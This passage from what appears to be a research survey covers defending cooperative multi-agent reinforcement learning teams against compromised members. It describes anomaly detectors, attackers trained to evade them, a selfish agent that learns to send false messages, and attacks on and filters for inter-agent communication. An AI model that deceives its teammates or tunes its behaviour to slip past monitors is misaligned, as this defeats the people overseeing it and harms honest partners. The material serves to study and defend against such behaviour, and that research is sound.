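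Inference becomes much harder when several agents are compromised. The MMM map has ten agents, so one compromised agent could be any of ten, but three could be any of 120 groups. Kazari and Dán trained BATPAL on this map for groups of three, treating each group as one large adversary. BATPAL won 32% of games against two reward-minimising members, compared with 24% for RAP and 6% for Gen-Maxmin, but no method won any games against three.

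### Why the true answer can do worse than a guess

Kazari and Dán trained two variants of BATPAL, one with no belief about the adversary and one that receives the adversary's true level and identity. Against the unseen reward-minimiser on 2s3z, these variants won 33% and 34% of their games respectively, while ordinary BATPAL, which infers the level and identity, won 72%. Across three unfamiliar attacks in each of two environments, the variant given the true values did worse than ordinary BATPAL in five of six cases.

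They attribute this to the label, which gives the severity of an attack but not how the adversary behaves. Suppose one carrier idles in five of ten lifts, chosen at random, and another lifts properly five times and then stops for good. Both make the reference team lose 50 points out of 100, so both have severity 0.5. The team can expect about 50 points against the first whatever it does, but it can earn 70 against the second by carrying together for five rounds and then working alone. A policy that is given only the severity receives the same input in both cases, so it responds with whatever worked against the adversary of that severity in training.

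Unlike the true label, which stays constant, a learned belief changes during the game, so it can give the policy information about what the teammate is doing now. If an unfamiliar adversary resembles level 2 at first and level 4 later, the belief can change to match. In Kazari and Dán's settings, too, the policy network has no memory of its own, so part of the learned belief's advantage may be that it is the policy's only record of the game so far. Giving the true label to a recurrent policy would separate the two explanations.

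### Partners nobody trained with

Both methods assume that the team trained together and that one member later went wrong. In ad hoc teamwork, an agent instead has to cooperate with partners it has never met, such as controllers from another company's power plant. Many ad hoc teamwork methods also infer a partner's type from its actions, but they usually assume that everyone wants the team to succeed. *Ad Hoc Teamwork in the Presence of Adversaries* (Fujimoto, Chatterjee and Ganguly, 2022) argues for dropping that assumption. It is a short position paper with no algorithm or experiments, and it lists what researchers would have to specify first: how often adversaries join the group, how varied they are, and how the reward depends on their number and type.

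Fujimoto and colleagues also point out that an agent may need to treat an adversary differently from a partner with little skill. The belief update in the carrying example can't make this distinction. It assigns the same 0.9 to a clumsy newcomer that drifts twice as it does to a saboteur, though the best response to the newcomer might be to help it. Adding a third type would fix the example, but in practice someone has to decide in advance which types exist.

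### Learning without identifying anyone

Sun and Wang's online method does not infer anything about individual teammates. Its central controller observes the state, the reward and its own plan, but not which parts of the plan a hidden coalition has overwritten. It learns only which plans still earn reward under interference. In the carrier example, the controller would only need to learn that plans to carry earn nothing and plans to work alone earn 4, whoever the idler is.

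This approach also makes demanding assumptions. The same agents must stay compromised in every game, the controller must see the whole state, and in each game it must solve an optimisation problem for which Sun and Wang give no efficient algorithm. If the coalition has to act before it sees the plan, the team may also need to randomise its plans, much as the coin-tossing agent does in the matching game.

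For $K$ games of $H$ steps, with $S$ states and $A$ joint actions, the expected avoidable loss is at most

$$114\,H^2 S \sqrt{A K \Lambda}$$

plus the response gap, where $\Lambda$ grows with the logarithm of $K$. Each step pays at most 1 point, so the loss can never exceed $HK$ anyway. Take a tiny problem with ten steps, ten states and two agents that have two actions each. Even with no response gap, the bound drops below $HK$ only after about 80 billion games. A bound of this kind is a worst case, and the method might learn far sooner, but the guarantee offers nothing to a team that has to cope with a bad teammate in its next game.

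## Detecting a misbehaving teammate from its behaviour

EIR-MAPPO and BATPAL learn to recognise a bad teammate from examples, so they have to train against adversaries, whereas an anomaly detector needs only examples of normal play. Each agent learns to predict what its teammates usually do, scores each action it sees by how well the action fits the prediction, and raises an alarm when a teammate's scores drift too far from normal. The team can keep its existing policies. However, most published experiments do not test a response to the alarm.

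After their attack on the StarCraft team, Lin and colleagues suggested a related defence in which each agent would estimate its teammates' action values or rewards and use the estimates to identify malicious members. The detector in *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kazari, Shereen and Dán, 2023) predicts the teammates' actions directly.

### Scoring each action

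Kazari and colleagues train the team first and then freeze its policies. For each teammate $j$, agent $i$ trains a recurrent network on 20,000 episodes of normal play. The network reads agent $i$'s own observations and outputs a probability $p_t(a)$ for every action $a$ that $j$ might take at step $t$. The action $a_t^j$ that $j$ then takes gets the score

$$z_t = \log \frac{p_t(a_t^j)}{\max_a p_t(a)}.$$

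The score is 0 if the teammate takes the most probable action, and negative otherwise. Agent $i$ averages the scores over a window of recent steps, or over the whole episode so far, and raises an alarm if the average falls below a threshold.

Suppose the network predicts that the third carrier will move steadily with probability 0.9 and drift with probability 0.1. A steady move scores 0 and a drift scores $\log(0.1/0.9) = -2.2$. An honest carrier that drifts in 10% of its moves averages −0.22, while a carrier that drifts in 90% averages −1.98, so a threshold of −1 separates them after enough moves. If the network cannot predict what a teammate will do and gives every action the same probability, every action scores 0 and the teammate is never flagged.

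Kazari and colleagues tested detection on two StarCraft maps (2s3z and MMM), a chase game called Tag, and Level-Based Foraging. One member was compromised, and an attack counted as detected once any teammate raised an alarm. They report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attacked episode looks more abnormal than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Against a member trained to minimise the team's reward, the AUC was 1 on both StarCraft maps, 0.980 in Tag and 0.979 in foraging. Against Lin and colleagues' attack on observations, it was 0.999 on both maps, 0.960 in Tag and 0.873 in foraging.

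On MMM, where a battle can last 150 steps, both attacks triggered an alarm in under ten steps on average, with almost no false alarms. When an attack began at a random point in the first half of the battle, detection took up to about 20 steps. Detection took a larger share of each 25-step Tag episode because agents there have only five actions and choose almost evenly among them at the start.

The near-perfect StarCraft scores may depend on information the units would not have. The detector, as defined, gives the observer its teammate's actions at every step, even when the teammate is out of view, as the original hostile Stalker was for most of the battle.

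### A running total for continuous actions

A robot's motor commands are continuous, so a network cannot list a probability for each one. Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2025), in *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the list with a bell-shaped Gaussian distribution. The network outputs its mean $\mu$ and its covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how the parts of an action vary together. The score keeps the same definition, and for a Gaussian it becomes

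$$z_t = -\tfrac{1}{2}(a_t - \mu_t)^\top \Sigma_t^{-1} (a_t - \mu_t).$$

If the prediction is right and actions have $d$ dimensions, this score always has mean $-d/2$ and variance $d/2$, even though the predicted action changes at every step. The detector therefore only has to notice that the average of a series has shifted, for which statisticians have a standard tool, the cumulative sum or CUSUM:

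$$C_t = \max\left\{0,\ C_{t-1} + \frac{-d/2 - z_t}{\sqrt{d/2}} - w\right\}.$$

The sum grows when actions fit the prediction worse than usual. The allowance $w$ pulls it back towards zero during normal play, so a long honest record does not dilute the evidence of a new attack. A second sum, with the sign reversed, grows when actions fit too well. Agent $i$ raises an alarm when either sum passes its threshold. For example, when $d = 4$, a normal score averages −2. If $w = 0.5$ and the threshold is 10, a teammate that suddenly starts scoring −6 adds about 2.3 to the first sum at each step and triggers the alarm on the fifth.

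The four test tasks were Multiwalker, in which five two-legged robots carry a package; Tag; World Comm, a larger chase; and Pistonball, in which ten pistons move a ball. Average scores in normal play were close to the theoretical values (−2.010 against −2 in Multiwalker). The AUC was at least 0.993 on every task against a member that minimised the team's reward. Kazari and colleagues report that the detector caught such damaging attacks in under five steps on average, at a very low false-alarm rate. This average leaves out attacks that the detector missed, whereas the 2023 average counted their delay as lasting until the end of the episode, so the two are not comparable.

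The older detector, applied after dividing each dimension of an action into intervals, had an AUC between 0.758 and 0.972 against the same attack and needed far larger networks. In Tag, even three intervals per dimension require 243 outputs, compared with 20 for the Gaussian. The older detector was still better in Tag and World Comm against random actions and small changes to actions. Agents that monitored only their own observations, not their teammates' actions, did little better than guessing, with AUCs of 0.61 in Multiwalker and 0.55 in Tag.

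Two compromised members were no harder to detect than one, because the detector scores each member separately and, unlike BATPAL, does not have to consider every possible group of members. The AUC for detecting both was at least 0.983 in Multiwalker and Pistonball.

### Damage and visibility

To do a lot of damage, a compromised member usually has to behave very differently from normal. To measure how far this limits an attacker, Kazari and colleagues trained attackers that knew about the detector and did less damage in order to be harder to detect. The table below shows the 2025 results. Each cell gives the team's lost reward, as a share of its loss under the reward-minimising attack, followed by the AUC.

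| Attack | Multiwalker | Tag | World Comm | Pistonball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimises reward | 100%, 0.996 | 100%, 0.993 | 100%, 0.995 | 100%, 0.999 |
| Knows the detector, version 1 | 89%, 0.929 | 99%, 0.988 | 90%, 0.992 | 91%, 0.907 |
| Knows the detector, version 2 | 81%, 0.954 | 88%, 0.968 | 69%, 0.912 | 61%, 0.876 |
| Random actions | 66%, 0.995 | 91%, 0.843 | 66%, 0.677 | 18%, 0.997 |
| Small changes to actions | 32%, 0.674 | 31%, 0.653 | 27%, 0.884 | 9%, 0.581 |

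The more cautious attackers did 12% to 39% less damage, and the detector still distinguished attacked episodes from clean ones fairly well (AUC 0.876 to 0.968). This supports the trade-off, at least for these attackers.

Kazari and colleagues conclude that only attacks with very limited impact can escape detection, but their own figures don't quite support this. In World Comm, detection of a member acting at random had an AUC of only 0.677. They describe the resulting loss as negligible, but the team's reward fell by 19%, from 37.6 to 30.4. In Multiwalker, small changes to actions were about as hard to detect and lowered the reward from −12.7 to −42.7.

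In the 2023 tests on the StarCraft maps and in Tag, attacks that were harder to detect also did less harm. Level-Based Foraging was a clearer exception. One trained attacker there did as much damage as the most harmful attack, but the detector caught it in only about 20% of episodes. Kazari and colleagues suggest this may be because the agents' observations have too little in common for one agent to judge another, or because the task needs such exact coordination that a small change in one agent's behaviour does a lot of harm.

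Kazari and Dán later gave the trade-off some theoretical support with a proposition that adversaries that differ greatly in severity must also differ by some minimum amount in how they act. The proposition assumes that agents observe the full state, so it does not address the first of those two reasons.

### Ranking traffic lights by suspicion

*BARD-MARL* (Murimi, 2026) examines the whole record of a run after it ends, rather than monitoring for alarms during the run. The agents are traffic lights in the SUMO simulator, one at each intersection, on grids of 25 and 100 intersections. They use an existing method, BayesG, in which each light learns which neighbours' information to use in each situation.

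BARD-MARL collects two kinds of evidence about each traffic light. First, it sorts all observations into eight groups of similar traffic situations and builds a graph of how the light moves from one combination of situation and action to the next. A light stuck on one phase has a small, simple graph. Second, it measures how far the light's probabilities of using each neighbour's information depart from a default of 0.2. An Isolation Forest then ranks the lights by suspicion. It repeatedly splits the data at random values and ranks highest the lights that take the fewest splits to separate from the rest.

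Murimi tested four attacks, with 10%, 20% or 30% of the lights compromised. The table compares the version that feeds both kinds of evidence to one Isolation Forest with a simple check for unusual observations. It gives the AUC for each, averaged over the three percentages.

| Attack | 25 lights: BARD-MARL | 25 lights: simple check | 100 lights: BARD-MARL | 100 lights: simple check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
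| Inverted queue data | 0.636 | 0.620 | 0.571 | 0.628 |
| Random sensor noise | 0.488 | 0.511 | 0.541 | 0.607 |
| Stuck on one phase | 0.592 | 0.337 | 0.905 | 0.705 |
| Coordinated phases | 0.607 | 0.380 | 0.889 | 0.713 |

On the larger grid, BARD-MARL works well against the two attacks that directly replace a light's actions, scoring 0.982 on both when 10% of the lights are compromised. Against false observations on that grid, it is close to guessing and does worse than the simple check. The communication evidence alone averaged 0.340 there, so it tended to rank honest lights as more suspicious than compromised ones. Ranking the lights by reward gave exactly 0.5 in every condition, as would happen if all the lights received the same reward.

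These results also depend on information that a real operator would lack. Murimi gives the detector the share of lights that are compromised, and the detector flags exactly that many. In the best condition, where ten of 100 lights were compromised, the detector correctly flagged about eight of them on average and wrongly flagged about two others.

### Most alarms can be false

Suppose a team has ten honest members and the detector has a 1% chance of wrongly accusing each of them during an episode. If these errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a clean episode is

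$$1 - 0.99^{10} = 0.096.$$

Suppose that one episode in 1,000 has a compromised member, and the detector catches 95% of these episodes. In 10,000 episodes, it would catch 9.5 of the ten that have a compromised member, on average. It would also raise a false alarm in about 955 of the other 9,990, so only about one in 100 flagged episodes would have a compromised member.

How often the detector's alarms are correct depends heavily on how common attacks are. If one episode in ten had a compromised member, the same detector would be right in about half of the episodes it flags. The AUC does not depend on this base rate, so an AUC of 0.99 alone does not determine what share of alarms are correct.

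The published tests are too small to show whether a detector is good enough for rare attacks. The 2025 study ran 500 clean episodes per task, so it could not measure a false-alarm rate below 0.2%. If the rate were 0.2% per member, about 2% of clean episodes would trigger a false alarm, and only about one alarm in 22 would be real. Both studies also seem to have counted false alarms only for the member that the attacker would later control, whereas an operator who doesn't know which member to watch has to watch all of them.

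Having several observers watch the same member increases the chance of a false alarm. Kazari and colleagues suggest requiring alarms from at least two observers, but this helps less when observers make the same mistake. If an honest team meets a situation that was rare in the recordings, all the observers' predictions may be wrong at once.

A team can also reduce false alarms by waiting for more evidence. *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) gives a test whose error rate holds however long the monitoring goes on. For each action, the monitor divides the action's probability under a suspected deviation by its probability under the agreed policy, and multiplies these ratios together over time. For an honest agent, the expected value of the product stays at 1, so the chance that it ever reaches $b$ is at most $1/b$. With $n$ agents,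 flagging an agent only when its product reaches $n/\alpha$ keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm at or below $\alpha$.

In a team of ten where honest members drift in 10% of their moves and a compromised member drifts in 90%, each drift multiplies the product by 9 and each steady move divides it by 9. For a 1% false-alarm rate across the whole team, the threshold is 1,000, which a member reaches after making four more drifts than steady moves. A compromised member gets there in five moves on average. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.01% raises the threshold to 100,000, which requires six more drifts than steady moves and takes a compromised member 7.5 moves on average. In the example with one bad episode in 1,000, about 90% of alarms would then be real if the test still caught 95% of bad episodes.

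That improvement is easy to make, but it requires an obvious deviation and a monitor that knows the state and the exact honest policy. Networks that predict a teammate's behaviour from partial observations only approximate that policy, so the guarantee does not cover them. Subtle deviations also take much longer to detect. In a simulated soccer game, Gauthier and colleagues found that detection time grew as $1/\epsilon^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the share of the deviating policy mixed into the normal one, so a deviation half as large took four times as long to detect.

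Another, faster test limits the expected share of accusations that are false. This doesn't solve the problem of rare attacks, because every accusation in an episode with no attack is false, so the limit there is only on the chance of making any accusation.

### After an alarm

A team can exclude the suspect, ignore what it says and does, or leave it in place and change the plan. These responses lose different amounts when the alarm is false. If the carriers exclude one of their three members, the other two work alone and earn 4. That is 4 points better than trying to carry with an idler but 6 points worse than carrying with an honest partner. Exclusion is therefore worthwhile only if the alarm is more than 60% likely to be right. If all three split up instead, and the suspect may still work, the threshold is 50%, as in the carriers' original choice. When only one alarm in 100 is real, exclusion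 loses an average of 5.9 points per alarm and splitting up loses 3.9, so the team would do better to keep carrying and watch for longer.

Watching for longer gives an attacker more time to do harm, and, as Sun and Wang point out, screening cannot undo an action already taken. In a 55-step battle on MMM, a ten-step delay lets the attacker act unchecked for almost a fifth of the battle.

Murimi tested the second response by cutting the communication links to flagged lights. Cutting links missed the success criteria set in advance, and in one condition with random sensor noise it did statistically significant harm. That harm is unsurprising because the detector barely beat guessing against that attack, so many of the lights it cut off would have been honest. Cutting a link also leaves a hostile light in control of its intersection.

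*BE-CTDE* (Huang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses detection to exclude misbehaving agents, though only from the learning process. The agents learn to reach their goals without colliding, but some ignore the shared policy and block others. After each episode, a verifier compares each agent's movements with those the policy recommended and flags any agent whose total deviation is more than 1.5 standard deviations above the group's average. Flagged agents lose tokens. The fewer tokens an agent has, the less it influences the next policy update, and an agent whose balance falls too low permanently loses all influence.

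In experiments, excluding agents detected as misbehaving led to up to 35% fewer collisions than detecting them without acting on it. Excluded agents stay in the environment and can still block a path, so any benefit comes from a better policy for the agents still on the team.

This detector is vulnerable to large numbers of bad agents because they raise the group average and spread that the verifier judges them by. Huang and colleagues prove that the detector can never flag more than two agents out of eight at once, or any out of three. The same threshold can flag honest agents in a team with no adversaries. If honest deviations followed a bell curve, it would flag about 7% of a large team each time. An honest agent that the verifier flags at most once in eleven rounds does not lose tokens on average, but an unlucky run of flags can still exclude it permanently.

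Kazari and colleagues' two detection papers describe evicting or replacing the compromised member, or adjusting the others' policies, as possible responses to an alarm, but they test only detection and don't measure how much reward a response would save. A fuller test would switch the team to a policy trained with a hostile member after an alarm, and would count both the reward saved in attacked episodes and the reward lost to false alarms in clean ones. The belief networks in EIR-MAPPO and BATPAL let the response change gradually with the evidence instead of in a single switch.

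Robot teams have their own fault-detection methods. For language-model agents, monitoring can examine the model's internal activations, and *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) looks for unusual ones. *Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Barbi, Yoran and Geva, 2025) tests monitoring together with intervention in teams of language-model agents and reports performance gains of up to 20%.

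## Attacks through messages between agents

A compromised StarCraft unit can mislead its teammates only through its behaviour, but a member of a team that exchanges messages can also send false ones. In the usual design, each agent's encoder, a neural network, turns its observation $o_i$ into a vector $x_i = f(o_i)$. The agent sends this vector to its teammates, and each receiver combines the vectors it gets and chooses an action. Because the messages are numbers, the learning algorithm can trace a receiver's mistake back through the message and adjust the sender's encoder, and over many games the team develops its own code.

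A receiver can simply average the vectors. It can also use attention, which scores each vector for relevance and takes a weighted average. A third option, the graph neural network, suits robots that can reach only their neighbours. Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write one layer of such a network, before its final non-linear step, as

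$$X' = \sum_{k=0}^{K} S^k X H_k .$$

The rows of $X$ are the agents' messages, and $S_{ij}$ is 1 if agent $j$ can send to agent $i$ and 0 otherwise. Multiplying $X$ by $S$ once adds up the messages from each agent's neighbours, and multiplying twice adds up those that arrive in two hops. The learned matrices $H_k$ determine how an agent uses the messages from each distance. An honest agent in the middle therefore relays a liar's false message to agents that the liar cannot reach directly.

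Receivers learn what messages mean by training only with partners that share their reward. Misleading a receiver would lower the sender's own reward, so senders learn not to mislead and receivers have no reason to check messages. Checking may also be impossible, since the most useful messages describe things the receiver can't see.

Suppose five drones report a target's position along a road as 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11, which average 10. If the last drone reports 61 instead, the average rises to 20. Shifting one of $n$ messages by $d$ shifts the average by $d/n$. An attacker that can send any value can therefore move the average anywhere, while one limited to small changes has less effect when there are more honest senders.

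Attention can undo this dilution because its weights depend on the messages. In the usual version, a message with score $z$ gets a weight proportional to $e^z$. If four honest messages score 0 and a false one scores 5, the false one gets 97% of the weight instead of 20%. The median of the five drone reports stays at 10, which is why some message filters use medians or votes.

### A selfish agent learns to lie

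Blumenkamp and Prorok tested whether an agent would learn to send false messages without any reward for deception. They used three grid-world tasks in which agents can exchange messages with others nearby. In the coverage task, six agents explore a map, and an agent earns reward for each cell it is the first to enter. Split coverage is similar, but only cells in the right-hand part of the map count. In path planning, 16 agents each have a goal and earn reward for every step they spend on it, and no two agents can occupy the same cell.

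They first trained each team to maximise the sum of its members' rewards. They then froze the team and replaced one member with an agent that learned to maximise only its own reward. Each cell in the table gives the average reward of an honest agent, followed by that of the selfish agent.

| Task | Everyone honest | Selfish agent, silent | Selfish agent, sending messages | After the others retrain |
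|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 67.1 | 58.6, 45.5 | 45.6, 103.7 | 60.8, 32.9 |
| Split coverage | 52.9 | 47.5, 27.6 | 34.8, 90.9 | 50.8, 10.4 |
| Path planning | 29.1 | 28.0, 17.8 | 8.9, 37.7 | 27.1, 5.6 |

Comparison with the silent case suggests that the messages account for roughly 13.0 of the 21.5 points each honest agent lost in coverage, 12.7 of 18.1 in split coverage and 19.1 of 20.2 in path planning. In all three tasks, sending messages more than doubled the selfish agent's reward.

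In the two coverage tasks, the lies mainly moved reward from the honest agents to the liar. In coverage, the six agents' total reward was 338.5 when the selfish agent was silent and 331.7 when it lied. In split coverage, the total was about 265 either way. Anyone monitoring only the team's total would have missed the deception. In path planning, the total fell from 437.8 to 171.2, with the liar gaining about 20 points and the other 15 agents together losing 286.5. If one agent misses a cell in coverage, another can still claim it, but in path planning no other agent can collect the reward for an honest agent's goal.

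Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a network to reconstruct an agent's observation from its message. It worked well on honest messages but decoded the selfish agent's messages into false observations. This alone is weak evidence of lying, because the network had learned only the honest code and would probably misread any unfamiliar one. Stronger evidence is that the receivers' internal estimates of which cells the team had covered became wrong. When the agents worked in separate areas and did not compete for reward, the selfish agent's messages made no difference to performance.

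Once the honest agents could learn again, they regained about 71% of the lost reward in coverage, 88% in split coverage and 90% in path planning, and the selfish agent ended up with less than it had earned without communication. Blumenkamp and Prorok call the recovered performance "on par" with the honest team's, which slightly overstates the recovery in coverage. The selfish agent apparently did not adapt in return, since Blumenkamp and Prorok leave training both sides together to future work. A team whose policies are fixed after deployment could not recover this way.

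### Vehicles that share what they see

In *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2021) studied false messages in perception rather than in reinforcement learning. Self-driving vehicles scan their surroundings with LiDAR, a laser sensor, and send each other feature maps, the intermediate outputs of their neural networks. Each receiver combines the maps to detect objects that it may not see clearly. The attacker adds a change $\delta$, with no entry larger than 0.1, to its own map to make the receiver miss real objects and detect ones that don't exist. Random noise of the same size had no effect.

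The table gives detection scores first without an attacker and then with one. The scores are average precision out of 100, and a detected box counts as correct only if it closely overlaps the true box.

| How the receiver combines maps | 2 vehicles | 4 vehicles | 6 vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 82.1 → 0.9 | 89.3 → 12.9 | 92.4 → 41.8 |
| Graph network with averages | 82.2 → 7.6 | 89.9 → 52.3 | 92.9 → 76.2 |
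| Graph network with medians | 82.1 → 12.8 | 87.1 → 67.7 | 90.8 → 86.3 |

Adding honest senders weakened the attack for every way of combining the maps, as averaging would suggest. Taking the median helped more with four or six vehicles than with two, as expected, since the median of two numbers is their average. With six honest vehicles, the median lowered performance by about two points because it discards some information.

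The score under attack depended on team size and on whether the attackers coordinated, as well as on the share of attackers. With the ordinary graph network and half the vehicles hostile, the score was 7.6 for a team of two, 28.3 for four and 35.1 for six. In the teams of four and six, the attackers planned their changes together. When the three attackers in a team of six each worked alone, the score was 51.6.

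Training with false messages defended well against attacks. In groups of four, three attackers reduced an ordinary model's score from 89.9 to 12.1, while a model trained against three attackers scored 88.5 and lost less than half a point when everyone was honest. A model trained against only one attacker fell to 75.3 against three. This supports the idea that receivers are vulnerable because they were not trained on false messages, but only for small changes. *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning* argues that many realistic attacks, such as replacing one word in a sentence with another, are not small in this sense.

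An outsider's attack was much weaker. Two networks trained for the same job can develop different codes, and a false message designed for one lowered the other's score only from 82.2 to 81.3. To strengthen the attack, Tu and colleagues had to intercept real messages and train a substitute network to imitate their code, which still lowered the score only to 71.8. Differences in code give little protection against a compromised member, because all the vehicles run the same network and an attacker that takes over one may be able to copy its weights.

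*All Vehicles Can Lie* (2026) proposes a defence for shared perception in groups where no vehicle can assume that another is honest.

### Which messages, receivers and moments matter

An attacker may be able to change only a few messages without being noticed, so it has to choose them well. Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026), in *Finding the Weakest Link*, consider an attacker that intercepts messages on their way to one agent and knows that agent's network. (A compromised member could alter only its own messages.) For each message from agent $j$ to agent $i$, the attack computes

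$$P_{ij} = \sum_k \left| \frac{\partial L}{\partial m_{j \to i,\,k}} \right| ,$$

where $m_{j \to i,\,k}$ is the $k$-th number in the message and $L$ measures progress towards a bad action. A large $P_{ij}$ means that a small change to the message has a large effect on $L$. The attack changes the messages with the highest values, picks the receiver with the highest total and waits until that total passes a threshold.

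Earlier attacks often defined $L$ so that any change of action counted as progress. Standen and colleagues tried two alternatives. One aims for the action that the receiver scores lowest, and the other favours each action in proportion to how badly the receiver scores it. The second is a compromise, because the worst action may be hard to induce, as Lin and colleagues found with their Stalker.

The tests covered 30 scenarios, which combined five versions of navigation, pursuit and traffic tasks with two ways of communicating and three attack rates. Standen and colleagues report that their method had the greatest impact in half of the scenarios, where it improved on earlier attacks by 42% on average. Choosing messages by $P_{ij}$ did at least as well as choosing them at random in 29 of the 30, but was often only slightly better.

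The damage from an attack can depend heavily on when it happens and which agent receives the message. In the larger traffic task, up to 20 cars share their observations, and each can only stop or go. With no attack, they had 0.14 collisions per episode. One earlier rule for choosing when to attack changed the targeted car's action every time, yet collisions rose only to 0.17 when it attacked on about a quarter of the steps. At the same attack rate, the new method changed the action 99% of the time and caused 13.6 collisions. Since a car has only one alternative action, most of this difference must come from which car was attacked and when. At the highest attack rate, however, another earlier rule caused more collisions than the new method (22.0 against 15.3).

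Teams using RIAL, a method in which agents learn to send one of a few symbols, were much harder to disrupt. In the same traffic task, no attack raised collisions above 0.67 per episode. But the attacks may have been too weak to test RIAL properly. Each symbol was a pair of numbers, each 1 or −1, and the attacker could move the pair by a distance of at most 1, which is halfway to the nearest other symbol. A compromised sender could send the wrong symbol instead. The RIAL agents may also have been hard to disrupt because they relied little on their messages, which would be a less useful kind of robustness.

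Some attacks raised the team's reward. In navigation with shared observations, for example, the reward rose from 1.56 to about 2 under several of the attacks at the lowest rate. Standen and colleagues acknowledge that a well-trained team should not benefit from having its actions changed, so some of these teams had not learned their tasks very well.

### Cutting agents off from one another

Agents without a message channel still get information by watching one another, and an attacker can cut that off too. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, trains StarCraft teams to cope with this loss. Its method, IBAL, randomly splits the team into two groups in each game and hides from each group the parts of its observations that reveal most about the other. It also sometimes replaces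 an agent's action with the one that reveals least to the other group, which in replays meant retreating. Neither attack falsifies messages, so the results don't show how teams handle false ones.

On 2s3z, this attack cut plain QMIX's win rate from 97.6% to 3.1%. WALL, the team trained against Wolfpack attacks, won 13.5% of its games, while IBAL's team won 78.7%. Averaged over undisturbed games and four other kinds of attack on that map, however, WALL won 91.5% and IBAL 91.2%. By the same average, IBAL was ahead by 4.3 points on a three-Marine battle and by 0.6 on a battle between Stalkers and Zealots. Much of IBAL's lead in the overall averages therefore comes from the attack it trained on.

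One comparison suggests that hiding information can be better training than falsifying it. In the battle of eight Marines against eight, with one Marine disabled, teams trained with hidden information won 88.4% of their games, compared with 78.1% for teams trained with random noise in the same places and 38.5% for teams trained with deliberately misleading values. In another battle, training with misleading values worked better than training with noise, but still worse than hiding the information. These tests did not include a lying teammate, so they don't show which kind of training would best prepare a team for one.

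### False messages and harmful actions compared

A false message does harm only if a receiver acts on it, whereas a harmful action changes the world immediately. Suppose the third carrier can and will lift but falsely reports a fault. If the others believe it, all three work alone and earn 6 instead of 10. The others could have avoided this loss by ignoring the report. If the third carrier idles instead, the lift fails whatever the others believe, and the team cannot earn more than 4 under any policy.

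Blumenkamp and Prorok's experiments with a silent selfish agent show roughly how much a team could gain by ignoring a liar. In path planning, blocking the liar's messages would raise an honest agent's reward from 8.9 to 28.0, close to the 29.1 of a fully honest team. In coverage, it would raise the reward from 45.6 to 58.6, well short of the fully honest team's 67.1, because the selfish agent's movements would still do harm and the others would lack an honest sixth partner.

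This requires knowing whom to ignore. A team that ignores everyone is safe from lies but loses the benefits of communication. Teams that Blumenkamp and Prorok trained without messages earned 63.2 per agent in coverage, 38.9 in split coverage and 22.4 in path planning. In all three tasks, they earned 6% to 26% less than honest teams with messages, but more than honest agents earned alongside a liar. Ignoring messages is not realistic in tasks such as Comm, where the listener depends entirely on the speaker.

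Agents that send false messages can also be harder to identify than agents that act badly. *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning* points out that an agent performs visibly worse when an attacker controls its actions, but its own behaviour doesn't change when the attacker alters its messages. A detector that compares actions with predictions may therefore flag the honest agent that acted on the false message.

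## Filtering, weighing and voting on messages

A receiver can only detect a lie in a message if it has something to compare the message with. Honest agents near one another see overlapping parts of the environment, so their messages should agree where their views overlap. *Gaussian Process Based Message Filtering for Robust Multi-Agent Cooperation* (Mitchell, Blumenkamp and Prorok, 2020) builds a filter on this idea. The filter needs only recordings of honest play.

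### Checking messages against one another

Each agent sends a mean and a standard deviation for every feature its encoder has learned. A Gaussian process, which models how values at different places vary together, learns how closely two agents' messages should match given their relative positions. The receiver then compares three explanations for each message: the sender is telling the truth, so its message fits those of its neighbours; the message describes a plausible scene unrelated to the sender's surroundings; or the message describes a scene that honest agents would never meet.

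The receiver uses Bayes' rule to find the probability of each combination $h$ of explanations for all the nearby agents. Agent $i$'s confidence in sender $j$ is the total probability of the combinations in which $j$ is truthful:

$$c_i(j) = \sum_{h:\ j \text{ truthful}} P(h \mid \text{messages, positions}).$$

The receiver multiplies $j$'s message by this number before adding the messages together. The number of combinations grows quickly, from 13 for six agents with at most one liar to 577 for eight agents with at most three.

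In the first test, six agents each saw a 9-by-9 patch of a 32-by-32 picture and had to tell whether the picture showed an aeroplane or a car. Guessing would be right half the time. The table gives the agents' accuracy with one liar of each kind.

| Liar | No filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 76.2% |
| Faulty, with no aim | 74.2% | 74.6% |
| Trained without knowing of any filter | 50.2% | 75.2% |
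| Trained to keep its messages within the normal range | 54.9% | 73.5% |
| Trained against this filter | – | 63.5% |

The filter almost cancels the effect of liars that don't know how it works. It often fails to detect the liar trained against it, and removes only 15% of the harm that this liar's messages would do to an unfiltered team. It still helps, because a liar has to tell milder lies to get past it. The strongest attack on the unfiltered team reduced accuracy to 50.2%, while the strongest attack on the filtered team reduced it to 63.5%. With a simpler filter, which checked whether each message was plausible on its own, the best-informed attacker reduced accuracy to 54.0%.

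The filter also needs an upper limit on the number of liars. With eight agents, accuracy was 70.7% to 76.8% when the number of liars was within the limit, and 52.2% to 57.8% when it exceeded the limit. Setting the limit too high reduced accuracy only slightly. With one liar, it was 76.8% with a limit of one and 75.1% with a limit of three.

The second test was the coverage task in which a selfish agent had learned to lie. Mitchell and colleagues measured how much of the map six agents had covered after 58 steps, when a perfect team would have finished. An honest team covered 71.9% without the filter and 70.4% with it. A selfish liar not trained against the filter cut coverage to 44.5% without the filter, about what agents moving at random achieve, but only to 64.9% with it. With the filter, each honest agent covered almost as much of the map as in a fully honest team (11.3% against 11.7%),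 so most of the remaining loss came from the selfish agent's movements. A liar trained against the filter cut the team's total coverage to 56.5%.

An honest team scored only 50.9% when the median of the messages replaced their sum, because the median also discards most of the useful information. The team had trained with sums, which put the median at a disadvantage. In the vehicle experiments of Tu and colleagues, using the median with honest senders reduced performance far less.

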